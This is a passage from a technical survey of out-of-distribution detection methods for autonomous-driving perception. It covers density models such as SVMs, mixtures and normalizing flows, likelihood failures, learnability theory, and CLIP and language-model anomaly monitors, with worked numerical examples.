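A common variant fits one Gaussian per class and uses the distance to the nearest one as the score. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) includes it as a baseline. The method suits a classifier whose images each show one object. A street scene has no single class, so a frame-level monitor needs another way to divide its training data.

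### Boundaries and densities

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the training features. It first maps each vector into a space of many more dimensions with a function φ, and then looks for the flat surface that separates the mapped training data from the origin by the widest margin. It solves

minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ − ρ, subject to w · φ(fᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

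where w and ρ set the direction and position of the surface. Each ξᵢ measures how far a training image falls on the wrong side, and ν limits the share of training images that may do so. With the sign reversed, the score is

s(x*) = ρ − w · φ(f*)

which is positive outside the boundary.

The software uses a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two vectors, instead of computing φ. With the common Gaussian kernel, w · φ(f*) becomes a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖f* − fᵢ‖²) over some of the training vectors, called support vectors. Far from all of them, the sum is close to 0 and the score is close to ρ. The constant γ sets how fast similarity decreases with distance. If γ is too large, the boundary shrinks to small regions around individual training images, and if it is too small, the boundary encloses the gaps between clusters.

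A Gaussian mixture model describes the training features by a probability density, the sum of K Gaussian curves:

p(f) = Σₖ πₖ N(f | μₖ, Σₖ), with the score s(x*) = −log p(f*)

The weights πₖ add up to 1. The expectation-maximisation algorithm fits the model by alternately computing how much of each training vector belongs to each curve and re-estimating the weights, means and covariances from these shares. Keser and colleagues choose K with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters.

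With one curve (K = 1), the score is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so the two rank images identically. With more curves, the model can represent separate clusters. Suppose a single feature is near −3 by day and near 3 at night, with a standard deviation of 1 around each value. A mixture of two equal curves gives a score of 1.6 at either centre and 5.4 halfway between them. A single Gaussian fitted to the same data would peak at the halfway point and so treat that value as the most familiar.

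A normalizing flow drops the assumption of elliptical clusters. It learns an invertible function g that turns the training features into a standard normal distribution, and it recovers the density of the original features with the change-of-variables formula:

p(f*) = N(g(f*) | 0, I) · |det J(f*)|

J is the matrix of derivatives of g, and its determinant is the factor by which g stretches volume near f*. Where g stretches space, it spreads out tightly packed features, so the original density there was higher. As before, the score is −log p(f*).

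Computing a determinant for a thousand features would normally be slow. Flows such as Real-NVP avoid the problem with coupling layers. Each layer splits its input u into two parts and changes only one of them:

v₁ = u₁ and v₂ = u₂ · exp(s(u₁)) + t(u₁)

Two small networks compute the scale s and the shift t from the unchanged part. To invert the layer, the software recomputes s and t from v₁, which still equals u₁, then subtracts t from v₂ and divides by exp(s). The logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the components of s. A flow stacks many such layers, varying which part stays unchanged, and training adjusts them to maximise the density of the training features.

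Suppose a flow has a single layer, the input is (1, 2), and for u₁ = 1 the networks return s = 0.693 and t = −3. Since exp(0.693) is 2, the output is (1, 2 × 2 − 3), or (1, 1). The log-density of (1, 1) under a two-dimensional standard normal distribution is −2.84. Adding 0.69 for the stretching gives −2.15, so the score is 2.15.

### Foreign images with high likelihood

A flow can also model pixels directly, without a feature network. The density it assigns to an image is usually called the image's likelihood. Bishop proposed rejecting low-density inputs in 1994, and by 2018 generative models seemed good enough to apply this to photographs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues then found, in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), that the models often assigned higher densities to out-of-distribution images than to in-distribution ones.

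They trained Glow, a flow model for images, on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and tested it on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They repeated the test with FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) for training and MNIST (handwritten digits) for testing. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is the average negative log₂ likelihood divided by the number of pixel values. A lower value means a higher likelihood.

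| Training set | Its own test images | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a difference of 1.075 bits per value comes to about 3,300 bits per image. The average house-number image therefore had a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of the average photograph of the kind used to train the model. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per value.

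The effect also appeared in a variational autoencoder and in PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it. Averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference, and the effect was present throughout training. It occurred in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs the higher likelihood.

### Explanations and corrections

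Nalisnick and colleagues attribute part of the effect to variance. House-number images have roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 photographs, but their variance is 20%, 11% and 21% lower in the three colour channels, so they cluster nearer the middle of the distribution, where the density is highest. In one dimension, for example, a standard normal distribution gives its own samples an average log-density of −1.42, and gives samples with the same mean but half the standard deviation a higher average of −1.04.

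The derivation uses a crude approximation and applies only to flows that stretch every image by the same factor, but it correctly predicted that moving pixel values towards mid-grey would raise the likelihood. Fog also reduces contrast, so a monitor based on pixel density might well assign a higher likelihood to a foggy street than to a clear one.

Ren and colleagues attribute the problem to the background. They treat an input as a background part and a semantic part, which contains the patterns specific to the training data. If the two parts are independent, the likelihood is p(background) · p(semantic), and the background can dominate it. In their main example, bacterial DNA, the likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence and separated known from unknown bacteria with an AUROC of only 0.626.

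Their remedy is a second model, p₀, trained on copies of the data with some values randomly replaced. The replacements destroy the specific patterns but leave the general statistics. The score is the negative log of the likelihood ratio:

s(x*) = −log [p(x*) / p₀(x*)]

The following made-up log-likelihoods show how the ratio can correct the order.

| Image | Background, both models | Semantic part, main model | Semantic part, background model | Total, main model | Ratio score |
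|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | −1,000 | −50 | −90 | −1,050 | −40 |
| Foreign | −800 | −120 | −90 | −920 | 30 |

The foreign image has the higher total likelihood because its background is simple. The background cancels in the ratio, so the ratio ranks the two images correctly. This cancellation depends on both models fitting the background equally well. The developer also has to choose how many values to replace. Ren and colleagues tune that number on a separate set of real or simulated outliers.

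Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, offer a simpler explanation, that simple images get high likelihoods. They averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, and the likelihood rose steadily as the images became simpler. They also estimated each image's complexity by its size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this size and the likelihood was stronger than −0.9 across all their datasets. The compressed size alone would therefore have detected out-of-distribution images about as well as the likelihood did.

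Their score subtracts the compressed size L from the negative log-likelihood, with both in bits per dimension:

s(x*) = −log₂ p(x*) − L(x*)

This score is again a likelihood ratio, with a general-purpose compressor in place of the background model. The table gives AUROC for Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

| Foreign images | Likelihood alone | Corrected for complexity |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.083 | 0.950 |
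| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.621 | 0.863 |
| Photographs of other classes (CIFAR-100) | 0.582 | 0.736 |

The correction helps most when the out-of-distribution images differ from the training images in overall complexity. CIFAR-100 is closer to the problem of an unknown object on an ordinary street, because its photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10 and differ mainly in what they show. The gain on CIFAR-100 was smaller, and with PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, AUROC rose only from 0.526 to 0.535. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models, a newer type of generative model, and proposes a similar correction.

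Another explanation is that familiar images don't necessarily lie where the density is highest. A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but almost all samples lie about √3,072, or 55, away from it, because the much larger volume at that distance outweighs the lower density. A sample at the exact centre would have the highest possible density but be extremely unusual.

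Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore test whether the log-likelihood is close to its usual value. For N inputs, the score is

s = | H + (1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ) |

where H is the average negative log-likelihood of familiar data. A likelihood that is too high now raises the score as much as one that is too low. The test detected several of the foreign datasets that the plain likelihood had missed. However, Serrà and colleagues point out that it needs batches of inputs of the same type. A car could average over successive frames, as SelfOracle does, which might work for fog but would dilute an object that appears in only one or two of them.

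### Why a perfect density model can still fail

All these explanations leave open the possibility that a better model would solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that it would not, even with unlimited data and no estimation error. Their argument starts from the principle that whether an object is an anomaly should not depend on how a file represents it. If two representations contain the same information, so that software can convert each into the other without loss, a detector should flag the same objects in both. Density does not satisfy this principle, because of the same change-of-variables formula that makes flows possible. In one dimension, when z = h(x), the new density is

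p(z) = p(x) / |h′(x)|

Stretching a region lowers its density and compressing it raises the density.

Suppose x is the brightness of a frame, from 0 to 1. In the training data, 80% of frames are spread evenly over the dark half and 20% over the bright half. The density is then 1.6 for a dark frame at x = 0.25 and 0.4 for a bright frame at x = 0.75. Now suppose the camera instead records z, using a response curve that stretches the dark half by a factor of 4 and compresses the bright half by a factor of 2 without losing any information.

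| Representation | Density of the dark frame | Density of the bright frame |
|---|---|---|
| Original brightness x | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Dark half × 1.6, bright half × 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Dark half × 4, bright half × 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The bright frame is less probable than the other frame in the original representation but more probable in the last. In the middle row, each half is stretched in proportion to its density. This makes the distribution uniform, so density can't be used to rank the frames. A typicality test also fails there because every frame has the typical density.

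Le Lan and Dinh prove that, in any number of dimensions, a continuous, invertible change of a single coordinate can give the points almost any density ranking. Even when the overall distribution is fixed in advance, such as to a standard Gaussian, an invertible map in two or more dimensions can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly without changing that distribution.

They also give an example with ordinary colour values. In a picture made of random pixels, nearly all are shades of black and about one in a thousand is white. The white pixels stand out, but they cover a range of colours about a thousand times smaller than the black pixels do, so the two densities are equal. A density score flags neither group, but it does flag a particular dark grey that a viewer would hardly notice.

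Unlike a plain density score, a likelihood ratio stays the same under a change of representation, because the change divides both densities by the same factor. But the ratio requires a background distribution, which is in effect a guess about where anomalies will occur. A plain density score also depends on such a guess, since it amounts to a ratio with a uniform background in whatever coordinates the data use.

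The explanation for Glow's failure depends partly on whether familiar and foreign images overlap. If the CIFAR-10 distribution could never produce a photograph of a house number, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero, and Glow's failure would be an estimation error. Le Lan and Dinh discuss work that takes this view. They answer that even slight Gaussian noise on the pixels makes the density positive everywhere, and that nobody knows in general whether anomalies lie outside the distribution. Their answer doesn't rule out estimation error in the experiments with Glow, but a detector that relies on the density being exactly zero would be too fragile for a noisy camera.

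A developer can respond by choosing the representation deliberately. Using features instead of pixels assumes that some differences between images matter more than others. A network trained to recognise objects tends to give two photographs of a cyclist similar features even if the light differs, so distances between features depend less on the light than distances between pixels do. Le Lan and Dinh accept that prior knowledge of this kind is the way forward, but add that the problem can persist even in features containing only relevant information, because an invertible map can change the density of those features too.

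Their theorem therefore rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that densities over the features of real networks usually fail, because nobody designs a network to reorder densities in this way. Whether a given feature space works has to be tested. Keser and colleagues report that densities over foundation-model features outperformed several older scores on street images. Features that do not vary with lighting help a monitor find unknown objects, but may cause it to miss nightfall.

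### When detection can be learned at all

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask more generally whether any algorithm trained only on ID data can learn to detect OOD data. They call the problem learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, gets as close as desired to the best detector in its class. The same rate of convergence must hold for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration. The table gives their main results in plain words.

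| Situation | Learnable? |
|---|---|
| ID and OOD inputs overlap | Not in general |
| No overlap, but no other restriction | Not for ordinary neural networks, unless the number of possible inputs is finite |
| A minimum gap between ID and OOD inputs, in a closed and bounded space | Yes, with a suitable class of detectors |
| A finite number of possible ID distributions | Only if, for each one, a single detector is nearly optimal both on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that may accompany it |
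| ID and OOD inputs together cover the whole space, nowhere too thinly or too densely | Yes, if a class of limited complexity contains a perfect detector |

When the ID and OOD distributions overlap, some images could belong to either. A detector should accept these images only if OOD images are rare, but the training data contain no information about how common they are. Fang and colleagues obtain largely similar results for AUROC, which does not depend on prevalence.

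Digital images meet the condition of finitely many inputs, but there are so many possible images that this helps little in practice. The condition of a minimum gap between ID and OOD images is more useful. Fang and colleagues note that under this condition the nearest-neighbour score approaches the best possible result as the training set grows, provided that the ID classes are themselves learnable. Detecting OOD images that closely resemble ID ones remains an open problem in their theory, and they conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere.

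Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that a lack of overlap between ID and OOD data does not guarantee learnability, even under a weaker definition that lets the necessary number of training images differ from one ID distribution to another. Their counterexample, which also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues, uses detectors that accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. The OOD data may all sit at a single value, and no algorithm can identify that value from a finite ID sample. Without further restrictions, if a share α of the inputs is OOD, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α). When 10% of inputs are OOD, this limit is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error rate of a detector that never raises an alarm.

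Garov and Chaudhuri give explicit algorithms. If every OOD input is more than a known distance τ from every ID input, the detector accepts any input within τ of a training point, which is the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training points fill the ID region. If that region has a known maximum size, the same number of training points is enough for every allowed ID distribution.

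The theory also covers a case without the fixed gap, in which a density is assumed to change smoothly, at a limited rate. If the OOD density is smooth, little of it can lie close to ID data, so small balls around the training points again work. If the ID density is smooth, the detector can estimate it and accept the regions where it is high enough. The first method is a distance score and the second is a density score, so each family has a setting in which it succeeds.

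The assumptions are hard to check for a driving camera, because a developer without OOD data cannot measure τ. The gap is also doubtful for small obstacles. Adding a box to a street scene changes only a few pixels, so the whole-frame feature vectors with and without the box may be closer together than those of two ordinary streets.

### Run-time cost and assumptions

Extracting the features often takes more compute than any other step, unless the monitor reuses features from the perception network. The table compares the scores by the compute they need after extraction and the assumptions each one requires about the features.

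| Score | Work per image after the features | Assumption about familiar features |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the mean | One dot product | They point in one common direction, and length is irrelevant |
| Nearest neighbours | Distances to up to n training vectors | They are dense enough to leave no large gaps, and Euclidean distance reflects the differences that matter |
| Mahalanobis | About D² multiplications | They form one elliptical cluster, or one per class |
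| One-class SVM | One kernel value per support vector | One kernel width suits the whole training set |
| Gaussian mixture | About K · D² multiplications | They form a few elliptical clusters |
| Normalizing flow | One pass through all the coupling layers | A learned invertible map can turn them into a single Gaussian |

Nearest-neighbour search needs significant computation and memory only when the training set is large. With 2,975 images and 1,024 features, a full search takes about 3 million multiplications, which is few compared with a vision network. With 10 million frames from a fleet of cars, it would take about 10 billion, and the stored vectors would fill 41 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Approximate search or a smaller sample of the training set reduces both. The computation and memory needed for the cosine score, the Mahalanobis distance, and a mixture or flow of fixed size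 do not grow with the number of training images.

A frame-level monitor also depends on one vector per image preserving the anomaly. Hofmann and colleagues use a toy example to show how averaging can remove it. Each familiar text has two words, with features near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each foreign text has two words, with features near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance or density computed from the averages can separate them.

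One study replaced the plain average with learned weights for a news summarisation model and tested the method on four out-of-distribution text datasets. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution texts, the method accepted 4.7% of out-of-distribution texts on average, compared with 39.7% for the Mahalanobis distance of the plain average. Image networks often average over patches in a similar way. Scoring each patch separately avoids the averaging, but the monitor then has to compute and threshold hundreds of scores per frame.

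## Language-guided scores

A language-guided score compares a new image with sentences, whereas density and distance scores compare it with images of normal driving. This lets a developer, or even a driver, describe in words what counts as normal. Most language-guided scores use CLIP, a model that places images and sentences in one feature space.

### How a sentence becomes a reference point

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors of the same length. Its training data were 400 million image-text pairs from websites, according to *TagFog* (2024), a paper on OOD detection. Training raises the cosine similarity between each image and its own text and lowers it between mismatched pairs. The vector of a sentence such as "a clear road in daylight" therefore ends up near the vectors of images that fit it. The sentence's vector can serve as a reference point, much like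 the mean vector of the training images, but the developer can compute it without images.

The similarities lie in a narrow range. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives typical values of about 0.3 for a matching image and text and 0.1 for a mismatched pair. The table shows invented similarities between three frames and three sentences. Two of the sentences describe normal driving and one describes an anomaly.

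| Sentence | Sunny street | Foggy street | Sunny street with a sofa in the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a clear road in daylight" | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| "a street with cars and pedestrians" | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| "a road in thick fog" | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

One way to get a single score is to divide the similarities by a small constant τ, apply softmax, and take the anomalous sentence's share. With τ = 0.01, a difference of 0.01 in similarity changes the ratio of two shares by a factor of 2.7. The sunny street then scores 0.002 and the foggy street 0.976.

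The sofa frame scores only 0.006 because none of the sentences mentions furniture. If the developer adds "furniture lying on the road", which has a similarity of 0.28 to this frame, the two anomalous sentences have a combined share of 0.71.

### A distance between lists of similarities

In *Language-Enhanced Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Mao, Jhong and colleagues (2024) encode the frame and m sentences with CLIP and keep the whole list of similarities π = (π₁, …, πₘ), where πⱼ is the cosine similarity between the frame and sentence j. The sentences may describe normal driving, anomalies or both. The developer can use π alone to represent the frame, or can add or append π to v, a vector of ordinary image features from a network such as ResNet.

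The next steps resemble the mean-based scores of the previous section. Mao and colleagues randomly split their images of normal driving into two parts. They average the vectors of the first part, compare each vector of the second part with this mean, and fit a Gamma distribution to the results, as SelfOracle does with reconstruction errors. The threshold is ψ = F⁻¹(φ), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the fitted distribution and φ is a confidence level such as 90%.

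If the mean for normal driving in the example is (0.28, 0.26, 0.21), the cosine distance from it is 0.0002 for the sunny street, 0.0007 for the sofa frame and 0.0202 for the foggy street. These distances are small because all the similarities are positive and of similar size, but the threshold is fitted to their scale.

The paper is inconsistent about which side of the threshold ψ counts as anomalous. One sentence puts OOD frames below it, and the next puts them above it. This is probably because the paper calls its measure a distance but computes it as a cosine similarity, which falls as a frame becomes more unusual. With φ = 90%, about 90% of normal frames lie below ψ, so raising an alarm below it would flag most normal driving. Raising an alarm above ψ makes sense only if the measure is a true distance, such as 1 minus the cosine similarity. This reading also fits the Gamma curve, which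 has a long tail towards large values, and gives an intended false alarm rate of 10%.

The cosine also does not depend on the overall level of the similarities. A frame that matched every sentence half as well as normal driving does, with the list (0.14, 0.13, 0.105), would have a distance of 0. If the method used only one sentence, the distance would be 0 for every frame with a positive similarity. The method therefore detects changes in how well the sentences fit relative to one another, but it can miss a frame that fits none of them.

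Combining the list of similarities with ordinary image features could fill this gap, because the features may change even when the similarities do not. In Mao and colleagues' simulated tests, the best language-only version slightly outscored ResNet features on average, but no combined version did.

### Class names and negative labels

The general CLIP scores come from image classification, where the sentences contain only class names. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, introduced maximum concept matching (MCM). They insert each known class into a phrase such as "this is a photo of a dog" and compute the similarity cᵢ between the image and each phrase. With the sign reversed so that a higher score means more unfamiliar, the score is

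s = 1 − maxᵢ [exp(cᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/τ)]

This score is the maximum softmax probability, computed from similarities instead of logits. It needs no training images and no guesses about what the unknown objects will be.

Liu and colleagues found that the energy score worked better than softmax for ordinary classifiers, but softmax works better for CLIP. CLIP's training does not make an image's similarity to the best class much higher than its similarity to the others. Ming and colleagues observe that an OOD image has nearly the same similarity to every class name. A familiar image is slightly more similar to one class name, and softmax enlarges that difference. Jiang, Liu and colleagues compared the scores without fine-tuning on photographs of 1,000 known classes, and measured an average AUROC of 0.908 for MCM, which uses softmax, and 0.796 for energy.

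MCM works less well with descriptions of whole scenes, because several can be true of the same frame. In the example, with only the two normal sentences and τ = 0.01, the sunny street scores 0.12 and the foggy street 0.27. But a frame with a similarity of 0.28 to both normal sentences would score 0.50, the highest possible value for two sentences, even though both describe it well.

NegLabel, the method of Jiang, Liu and colleagues, adds words for things outside the known classes. It takes nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large lexical database, and keeps the 10,000 that are least similar to the known class names. The score is the share of these negative labels in the softmax:

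s = N / (P + N)

P is the sum of exp(c/τ) over the known labels, and N is the same sum over the negative labels. Because P includes all the known labels, confusion between two of them does not raise the score, which avoids MCM's problem with overlapping descriptions. NegLabel divides the negative labels into 100 groups and averages the groups' scores to limit the effect of an accidental match.

The argument for using so many labels is that the expected difference in match counts grows faster than the random variation. Suppose each negative label has a 1% chance of matching a familiar image and a 2% chance of matching an OOD image, independently of the others. With 100 labels, a familiar image gets 1 match on average and an OOD image gets 2, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.4, so the two groups overlap heavily. With 10,000 labels, the averages are 100 and 200 and the standard deviations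 are 10 and 14, so the groups barely overlap.

Real labels are not independent, and useful ones run out. AUROC rose from 0.916 with 1,000 labels to 0.942 with 10,000, then fell to 0.927 with 50,000. Ten thousand randomly chosen words gave 0.920, so selecting the labels also helped. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, NegLabel accepted 25.4% of OOD images, compared with 43.9% for MCM. The extra computation takes about a millisecond per image.

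These results show that a long list of irrelevant words can help even when nobody knows which objects will appear. But the familiar images were mostly photographs of single objects, while the OOD images were plants, scenes and textures. An ordinary street contains many harmless things, such as shop displays and statues, that a list of driving classes omits, so a frame-level monitor with thousands of negative labels might raise many false alarms.

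### Text-driven segmentation

*Leveraging Text-Driven Semantic Variation for Robust OOD Segmentation* (Song and Lee, 2025) applies negative labels to the pixels of road scenes. The method connects CLIP's two encoders to Mask2Former, a segmentation network that predicts masks and a class for each. The text vectors act as queries, which the decoder compares with the image features to find matching regions.

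The method draws 10,000 words from WordNet to obtain OOD queries, keeps those with low similarity to the known classes, and sorts them into 50 groups by their distance from those classes. The network learns one prompt vector per group, trained to match the group's average text vector. Two extra loss terms preserve the link between text and images during training. The first penalises changes in CLIP's global image features, and the second matches the features at each pixel to the text vector of the correct class.

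Song and Lee also train the system on outliers by pasting objects from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, into Cityscapes street scenes. In half of the training passes, on average, they disturb the features of the pasted objects with random noise to make the objects more varied. In the paper's introduction, they present this noise as an alternative to inserting external objects, but their experiments use both, so the method is a form of outlier exposure.

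The table compares the results with those of RPL+CoroCL, an image-only method with the second-best average precision in the paper's comparison. For FPR95, anomalous pixels are the positive class.

| Test set | Average precision, text-driven | Average precision, RPL+CoroCL | FPR95, text-driven | FPR95, RPL+CoroCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes, synthetic | 99.0% | 92.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Fishyscapes, Lost and Found | 69.7% | 70.6% | 15.0% | 2.5% |
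| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 93.9% | 88.6% | 1.1% | 7.2% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 95.3% | 96.9% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Road Anomaly | 81.6% | 71.6% | 8.0% | 17.7% |
| Mean | 87.9% | 84.0% | 5.4% | 5.7% |

The text-driven method has better averages and needs about a quarter of the computation. But it does worse on both sets of real road obstacles, and on Lost and Found it raises six times as many false alarms at the same recall. These may well be the most relevant results in the table for a car.

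It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from language. On the synthetic Fishyscapes images, the OOD prompts raised average precision from 92.2% to 99.0%, but a single prompt gave almost the same result as 50, so the range of semantic distances made little difference at the pixel level. The range helped more with object outlines, where the overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 89.9% to 94.0%.

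*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) also uses learnable text prompts and aligns both pixel features and whole masks with CLIP's text space. *ALOOD* (2026) uses only CLIP's text encoder and extends the approach to LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses.

### Monitors that ask a language model

A similarity score treats each sentence separately, but some hazards are unusual combinations of familiar things. Tesla cars have reacted to traffic lights carried on a truck and to a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues call these cases semantic anomalies in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023). The object detector arguably identifies the traffic light correctly, but the car should not obey it.

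One monitor first uses an object detector to turn the frame into a list of descriptions, such as "a traffic light on a truck". A large language model then assesses whether each item is common, whether it could influence the car and whether the car can drive safely near it. Finally, it classifies the whole scene as normal or anomalous.

In the driving simulator CARLA, the monitor detected 92% of 50 anomalies and raised false alarms on 22% of 1,585 normal observations. A Mahalanobis distance on the object detector's features detected 48% of the anomalies, with a false alarm rate of 21%. One alarm at any time while an anomaly was visible counted as a success, which favours detection. Many of the errors came from the object detector. When the simulator supplied correct descriptions instead, the language model detected every anomaly and its false alarm rate fell to 8%.

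The same monitor flagged only 9% of the object detector's mistakes, with a false alarm rate of 42%. SCOD, a method that estimates the detector's uncertainty, found 80% at a similar false alarm rate. A language model that receives only a list of objects is unlikely to detect errors in the list, so this kind of monitor can supplement a confidence score but not replace it.

Speed is another problem. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4, queried over the internet with step-by-step reasoning, took an average of 18.9 seconds to answer. A car at 50 km/h travels about 260 metres in that time. GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds, in which the car would travel about 43 metres. Newer models may answer faster, but a car would still need a safe plan to follow while it waits.

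One system has two stages. The fast stage converts a description of the scene into a text vector and computes a nearest-neighbour score by comparing it with stored vectors from normal operation. With a small text model, object detection and computing the text vector together take about 0.05 seconds on an onboard computer. If the score passes the threshold, the slow stage uses a large language model to assess whether the anomaly matters, while the controller keeps several safe recovery plans available. In 500 simulated drone scenarios, the drone always reached the recovery area chosen by the language model, compared with 23% for an earlier controller that ignored the language model's delay.

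The fast stage can also be more accurate than asking a large model. In simulated driving, the fast stage detected 95% of anomalies with a false alarm rate of 5% when it used text vectors from Mistral, a language model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, detected 89% with a false alarm rate of 10%, even with step-by-step reasoning. Mistral had an advantage because it received correct object lists from the simulator, while GPT-4V had to interpret the images. Mistral took 0.32 seconds per vector, much longer than the small text model, but the small model detected only 69% of the anomalies.

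Some newer monitors skip the written description. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes giving a vision-language model several recent frames and a fixed prompt about safety. *SENSE-VAD* (2026), a study of anomalies in driving video, gives reason for caution. When the prompt was about what the model perceived, its answers included the relevant road users in 81.2% of anomalous frames and 79.5% of normal ones, so they barely separated the two. When the prompt was about safety, the model labeled every frame anomalous.

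### Control and wording

The main attraction of language-guided scores is that a person can set and read them. A driver could tell the monitor to expect a clear, bright and open road, and after an alarm could see that the similarity to "a road in thick fog" had risen. Elhenawy (2025) provides some support for this on real roads, reporting in *Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* that CLIP learned to recognise varied road and weather conditions in about 80 hours of driving video. With Mao and colleagues' method, a new sentence changes the list of similarities, so the software has to recompute the mean and the threshold, which takes little work if it has kept the CLIP vectors of the normal frames.

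The user's choice of words also affects the results. In simulated tests by Mao and colleagues, the basic version had a mean F1 of 73.8% with normal descriptions and 76.9% with anomalous ones. Elhafsi and colleagues reversed the verdict in two examples by changing the order of the objects in the description. In another case, the language model interpreted "house on the sidewalk" as a house blocking the sidewalk.

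The two segmentation methods use learned prompts, which reduce the dependence on hand-written phrases. But a learned prompt is a vector that may not correspond to any phrase, so the user can't read or edit it. For a monitor meant to give users control, it may be better to test several phrasings of each sentence on recorded driving and average their similarities.

### Hazards nobody listed

*AD4AD* (2026), a benchmark of anomaly detectors for driving, argues that possible road hazards are virtually unlimited and that developers cannot anticipate them all. This is a serious problem for any score that depends on descriptions of anomalies. MCM avoids it by using only the names of known classes, and NegLabel reduces it by using negative labels that cover a large part of the dictionary. *NegAS* (2026), which scores individual objects, uses a language model to propose negative labels and keeps those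 least similar to the known classes.

Choosing words that are far from the known classes can leave out hazards whose names are very similar to those of normal road objects, such as a fallen traffic light. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that current selection rules are heuristics that do not correctly capture how meanings relate, and proposes a correction for the resulting bias.

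A longer word list also does little to help detect familiar objects in the wrong place. *LARAD* (2026) argues that methods based on vision-language models have no explicit way to represent spatial relations, so they struggle to judge whether an object fits its surroundings. The language-model monitors can partly solve this problem if the scene description includes the relation that makes the object dangerous.

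### What "unknown" means for a model trained on the web

CLIP's training data probably includes sofas, elephants and perhaps even sofas on roads. An object that a network trained on Cityscapes never learned to recognize may therefore be well represented in the monitor's training data. Ming and colleagues and Miyai and colleagues avoid this problem by defining OOD by the classes in the task, regardless of CLIP's training data.

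This definition is reasonable for a driving monitor. The monitor's purpose is to warn that the perception network has no class for the sofa, and being able to recognise a sofa helps it do that. But under this definition, high accuracy on animals and furniture shows only that CLIP can recognise common objects outside the driving classes, not that it would notice something absent from its training data, such as a new type of vehicle.

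The same concern applies to language models. Elhafsi and colleagues based their traffic-light and stop-sign scenes on incidents that people had already reported online, so the model's training data may have included similar cases. A stricter test would use objects and incidents that first appeared after the training data was collected, and compare the results with those for older ones.

### Small objects in a whole frame

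CLIP encodes a whole frame as one vector, so a small obstacle may hardly change it, as with other frame-level features. The clearest evidence comes from *Towards Explainable, Safe Autonomous Driving with Language Embeddings for Novelty Identification* by Greer and Trivedi (2024), who group CLIP image vectors into clusters and call an image novel if its vector falls outside them. A language model describes the novel images afterwards, but the score itself uses no text.

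Greer and Trivedi tested the method on sets of similar images, each with one different image added. When they added a picture of fog or snow to 175 pictures of normal motorway traffic, the method isolated it with no false alarms. It did much worse when they added a street scene without pedestrians to 500 with pedestrians, flagging 88 images as novel. Three of the 500 were nearly identical to the added image except for pedestrians far in the distance. The results are optimistic because Greer and Trivedi tuned the clustering limit separately for each set.

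One solution is to find the object first. *Have We Ever Encountered This Before?* (2023) segments unknown obstacles on the road, then uses CLIP to match them with text queries. NegAS also works on individual objects. In both cases, an object that the first stage misses never gets a language score.

Scoring pixels avoids that first step, but Song and Lee's weak result on Lost and Found suggests that small objects are still hard to detect. Their image encoder divides the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which may be too coarse for a distant box.

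Text models can also become less accurate as a written description includes more objects. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, this happened with the small text model but not with the larger Mistral model.

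## Comparisons under simulated weather and image corruption

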